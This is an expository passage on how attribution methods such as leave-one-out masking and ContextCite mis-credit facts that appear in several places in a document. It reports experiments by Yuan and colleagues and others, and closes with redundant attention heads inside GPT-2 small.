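People often give a language model a long report, ask a question about it and then want to know which passage the answer came from. Masking works the same way for question answering as for classification, except that v(S) is now the model's success in giving the answer, or the probability it assigns to that answer, when only the passages in S are visible. If two passages state the same fact, either is enough, so masking one may barely change v(S), just as deleting "entertaining" may barely change the score of an enthusiastic film review. If the answer combines numbers from two pages, both passages must be visible, so they form an AND.

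Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, give an example from MMLongBench-Doc, a set of questions about long PDF documents. The answer to one question, the largest percentage of voters who thought there was more mudslinging than in earlier elections, is 92%. The benchmark marks a chart on page 7 as the evidence, but the text on page 7 also gives the number, as do a chart and a sentence on page 34, so the rule is an OR of four passages. A question about a ratio combines AND and OR, because it needs both the numerator and the denominator, and each may appear in several places.

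Of the 154 test questions to which this analysis applied, 19.5% had a copy of a required fact outside the marked evidence. In a larger sample that included these questions, the share was 14 of 26 for financial reports and 1 of 24 for tutorial slides. The language model Claude did the annotation, and two people who rechecked part of it found that it had missed some copies. Correcting for this would raise the rate to 30–33%, but the correction depends on only 15 questions.

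### Masking one copy, then all of them

For the masking experiment, Yuan and colleagues selected 56 facts with a copy on another page and 98 controls whose key number or phrase seemed to occur only in the marked passage. Each model received six pages, including the marked page, any page with a copy, and other pages that a keyword search ranked highly. Three models received the pages as images, with grey boxes over the masked lines, and Qwen3-4B received them as text, with a placeholder for each masked passage.

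The table covers only questions that the model answered correctly with nothing masked.

| Model | Questions with a copy | Still correct, marked passage masked | Still correct, all copies masked too | Controls still correct, marked passage masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29 | 86% | 31% | 16% |
| InternVL3-8B | 26 | 77% | 31% | 20% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 32 | 94% | 53% | 33% |
| Qwen3-4B (text) | 25 | 76% | 20% | 11% |

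Depending on the model, 41% to 56% of the correct answers stayed the same under the first mask but changed under the second. In these cases, the leave-one-out test correctly shows that the marked passage is unnecessary, but the answer still depends on the document. Masking random lines of the same total area changed only 4% to 10% of answers, so damage to the pages can't explain the result.

For Qwen3-4B, masking the copies and leaving the marked passage visible also preserved 76% of the answers. If we treat all the copies of a fact as one passage, the average pairwise interaction score is about 1 − 0.76 − 0.76 + 0.20 = −0.32. The score is negative, as it would be for an OR, but a pure OR would score −1. The score is closer to 0 because masking both passages still preserved a fifth of the answers, and masking only one lost about a quarter.

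If passages A and B both state a fact and the model can answer from either, masking one tests whether that passage is necessary, and masking both tests whether the answer depends on the fact. These tests don't show which passage the model used, because the results are the same whether it used A, B or both.

The difference matters for systems that mask the passage a model cites and withhold the answer if masking doesn't change it. If Qwen2.5-VL always cited the marked passage, such a system would withhold 86% of its correct answers to questions with copies and 16% of those to the controls. But only 18% of the regions that Qwen2.5-VL cited in a readable format overlapped any statement of the fact, so Yuan and colleagues draw no conclusion about deployed systems.

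### Controls that had copies after all

Before the experiment, Yuan and colleagues decided that at most 20% of correct answers should survive masking on the controls that a model couldn't answer without the document. Qwen2.5-VL (14.0%) and Qwen3-4B (11.6%) met this limit. InternVL3 (20.4%) and GPT-6.1 Sol (28.4%) did not, so by this rule the masking is not validated for them.

The researchers then read the surviving answers. In 8 of 11 cases for InternVL3 and 14 of 19 for GPT-6.1 Sol, the fact was still in the input, for example in a picture or on another page. In the other five GPT-6.1 Sol cases, the model had apparently recalled the published source. Excluding the controls whose fact was still visible lowers the rates to 6.5% and 9.4%, but the researchers made this exclusion after seeing the results.

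These failures don't inflate the main result, which counts only answers that fail when all copies are masked but not when one is. If the answer can be found elsewhere, the model can still give it under both masks. Two bigger limitations are that the sample was small and selected, and that every input in the copy group contained a copy by design. On the inputs from the separate test sample, the effect was still 40% to 55%. The experiment is good evidence that the problem exists, but not of how often it occurs in ordinary use.

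### A filter that removes repeated facts

Some benchmarks use masking to decide which passage is the right one to cite. De Grandis, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026), in *DocAttriBench*, did this for about 296,000 questions. They masked each paragraph, table or picture on a page in turn and calculated

score = log(perplexity with the element masked) − log(perplexity on the full page)

Perplexity rises as the model assigns the answer a lower probability, so the score in this leave-one-out test is the average drop in the answer's log-probability per token when an element is removed. The element with the highest score counts as the correct citation. The filter drops a question if that score is too low or too close to the second-highest.

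If two elements on the page each state the answer, both can score near 0, and the question then fails the first condition. If the answer requires both elements, both can score high, and the question may fail the second condition. The filter therefore favours questions whose answer depends on a single element.

Yuan and colleagues compared the filtered benchmark with 145 single-page questions they had annotated. Filtering kept 68% of the questions whose fact was stated only once in the document (78 of 115) but only 37% of those whose fact was repeated (11 of 30). The share of questions with a repeated fact fell from 21% to 12%.

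The samples are small, and Yuan and colleagues had no records of the filter's decisions. They also didn't check that every question had been a candidate. Copies on other pages can't have affected the filter directly, because it processed one page at a time. But facts with copies elsewhere were more likely to be repeated on the marked page. Their key number or phrase appeared in at least two blocks of text on that page in 50% of cases, compared with 16% for other facts.

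The remaining citations are mostly accurate. Of the 45 that the researchers could check, 40 covered the marked evidence. However, a method could do well on this benchmark without being tested much on repeated facts.

### Equal scores from ContextCite

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, mask many passages at once instead of one at a time. Their method resembles LIME and usually treats each sentence as a source:

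1. Delete each source with probability ½, independently of the others. Repeat this to make, for example, 32 shortened contexts.
2. For each one, calculate the probability that the model would give its original answer, and convert it to a logit.
3. Fit a linear model that predicts the logit from the sources present. A lasso penalty pushes most weights to zero.
4. Report each source's weight as its score.

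Suppose there are two passages, A and B, and the logit is D higher when the model has the information it needs. The deletions are independent, so if we ignore the lasso's shrinkage, the weight of A is the average logit with A present minus the average logit with A absent.

- If A and B are copies, the logit is always at its higher level with A present. With A absent, it is at that level half the time, when B is present. The weight is D − D/2 = D/2.
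- If the answer needs both, the logit is at its higher level half the time with A present and never with A absent. The weight is D/2 − 0 = D/2.

B gets the same weight as A in both cases, so a reader can't tell from the scores whether the passages are alternatives or must be combined. Only the constant in the linear model differs. For the copies, it is D/4 above the language model's logit on a blank context, and for the passages that must be combined, it is D/4 below that logit. ContextCite fits this constant but doesn't report it as part of the attribution.

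When k passages state the same fact, each gets a weight of D/2^(k−1) under either rule. Each of the four statements of the mudslinging figure would therefore get D/8, while a single statement with no copies would get D. Only about two of 32 shortened contexts would omit all four.

In one of Cohen-Wang and colleagues' examples, Llama-3-70B had to name an artist who had worked with King Crimson and released a solo album in 2011. The answer was Steven Wilson. The two highest scores, 7.96 and 5.17, went to passages about the album and about Wilson's work with the band. A reader can guess from the question that the model combined the passages, but two descriptions of the same album could also have produced two high scores.

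Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that linear models often predict the effects of deletion well, but they warn that the models may fail when many sources contain the same information. They suggest testing the predictions on deletions not used to fit the model. This would help, because a linear model explains only k/(2^k − 1) of the variation under the pure rules above, or 67% for two passages and 27% for four. But the share is the same for copies as for passages that must be combined, so a poor fit doesn't show which rule applies.

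Yuan and colleagues ran ContextCite on Qwen3-4B with 128 random deletions of text blocks. When a fact had copies, the marked block scored about a third as much as a control's, and its average rank fell from 2.7 to 13.0. The statements of a fact together scored about as much as a control's marked block. This is roughly what the calculation predicts for two copies, which would get a half each, or three, which would get a quarter each. The rankings were only moderately stable between 64 and 128 deletions (a correlation of 0.46), so the researchers report only averages.

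The number of deletions limits the fit in practice. *Tokengeist* (2026), which traces sources through conversations with AI agents, used 64 deletions for conversations with a median of 77 sentences. When there are fewer deletions than sentences, a linear fit has no unique solution without the lasso penalty. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) argues that the lasso can still work with fewer deletions than sources, because an answer usually depends on only a few sources. Repeated facts weaken that argument, since they increase the number of relevant sources and reduce the weight of each.

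The model's memory can act as another copy of the fact, which masking the document cannot hide. *Cited but Unused* (2026) tested whether attribution methods could identify the source of a model's claims. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the leave-one-out test scored between 0.54 and 0.67 across six models. ContextCite scored 0.51 on the one model it was tested on. The paper attributes the weak results to redundancy, since a model can often produce the same value from other sources or from memory.

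### Masking equivalent passages together

If the copies of a fact are known, one can mask them together. All the passages that state a required fact form a breaking set, like {"good", "refreshing"} in the beer review. For a ratio, one would mask every statement of the numerator in one run and every statement of the denominator in another. Each passage must also be masked alone, because masking A and B together removes the answer whether either one suffices or both are necessary.

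Finding the copies is harder. Yuan and colleagues used Qwen2.5-VL to write down the fact in the marked passage and its key numbers or phrases. They then searched for up to 33 other blocks of text and used the model to judge whether each stated the same fact by itself. Finally, they masked the original passage and every block judged to state the fact.

| What the mask covers | Qwen2.5-VL still correct | InternVL3 still correct | Qwen3-4B still correct |
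|---|---|---|---|
| Marked passage only | 86% | 77% | 76% |
| Automatically found group | 38% | 35% | 32% |
| All annotated copies, as whole blocks | 24% | 23% | 20% |
| Every block with a key number or phrase | 21% | 19% | 8% |

Masking the automatic groups produced about 78% of the reduction that came from masking all the annotated copies. Masking the same amount of unrelated text had little effect. But across whole documents, the search found only about half of the pages with copies, short of the researchers' target of 70%.

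Masking every block that contains a key number or phrase needs no checking step and removes more answers than masking the checked groups, but it covers three times the area. Only 27% of the extra blocks it masks are copies, compared with 61% for the checked groups, since a number such as 41% can appear in a report for many unrelated reasons. It also changed whether the answer was correct for 9.5% of the controls, compared with 3.3% for the checked groups.

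The checked version may need more than 30 short model calls for each fact, which is similar to ContextCite's 32 runs, although each check involves only a small part of a page. ContextCite could also treat a known group as a single source, which would give the group the full weight D instead of dividing it.

*MaxShapley* (2025) builds the OR into its scoring. A language model splits the answer into key points and rates how well each source supports each point. For each point, a set of sources is given the rating of its best source, and Shapley values then divide the credit. Two sources rated 0.9 and 0.6 get credits of 0.6 and 0.3. The method needs no masking, but it measures which sources support the answer, not which ones caused the model to give it. It can also miss an AND, because two sources that support a point only in combination may both get low ratings.

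Whether divided credit is a fault depends on what the scores are used for. *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025) treats low values for repeated documents as desirable, since this rewards creators for information that nobody else provides. But a low score could mislead someone checking an answer into thinking that a passage doesn't support it.

### Components that take over inside a network

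Redundancy also occurs between the parts of a language model. Gong, Lu and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small completes "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary" in *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026). Three attention heads help to write the name, but disabling them changed its 2.57-logit lead over the competing name by only 0.28 logits, because eight backup heads compensated. Disabling both groups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. The researchers find such backups by measuring how much more each head matters once the main heads are disabled. This method scored 0.94 at identifying the known backups, on a scale where 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.67 for the best method that examined only the intact model.

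In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) dispute that backups switch on when other parts fail. In four larger models that judged statements true or false, they found components that already worked against the correct answer in the intact model. As they weakened the main signal, this opposition weakened roughly in proportion. The output can therefore stay nearly the same without a backup taking over. Seven of the ten heads they could test in GPT-2 small followed the same pattern. Whether a backup switches on or opposition weakens, damaging two components together can have a larger effect than the sum of damaging each alone, so such a result doesn't prove that the two form an OR.

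Chen and colleagues distinguish the types of gate by combining a search that breaks connections with one that restores them. Connections that only the first search finds are classed as AND, those that only the second finds as OR, and those that both find as additive. The two searches must return similar numbers of connections, or additive ones can be misclassified. In GPT-2 small, the inputs to an OR gate were much like copies of a fact, since they almost always came from components with the same function. AND gates typically combined different functions.
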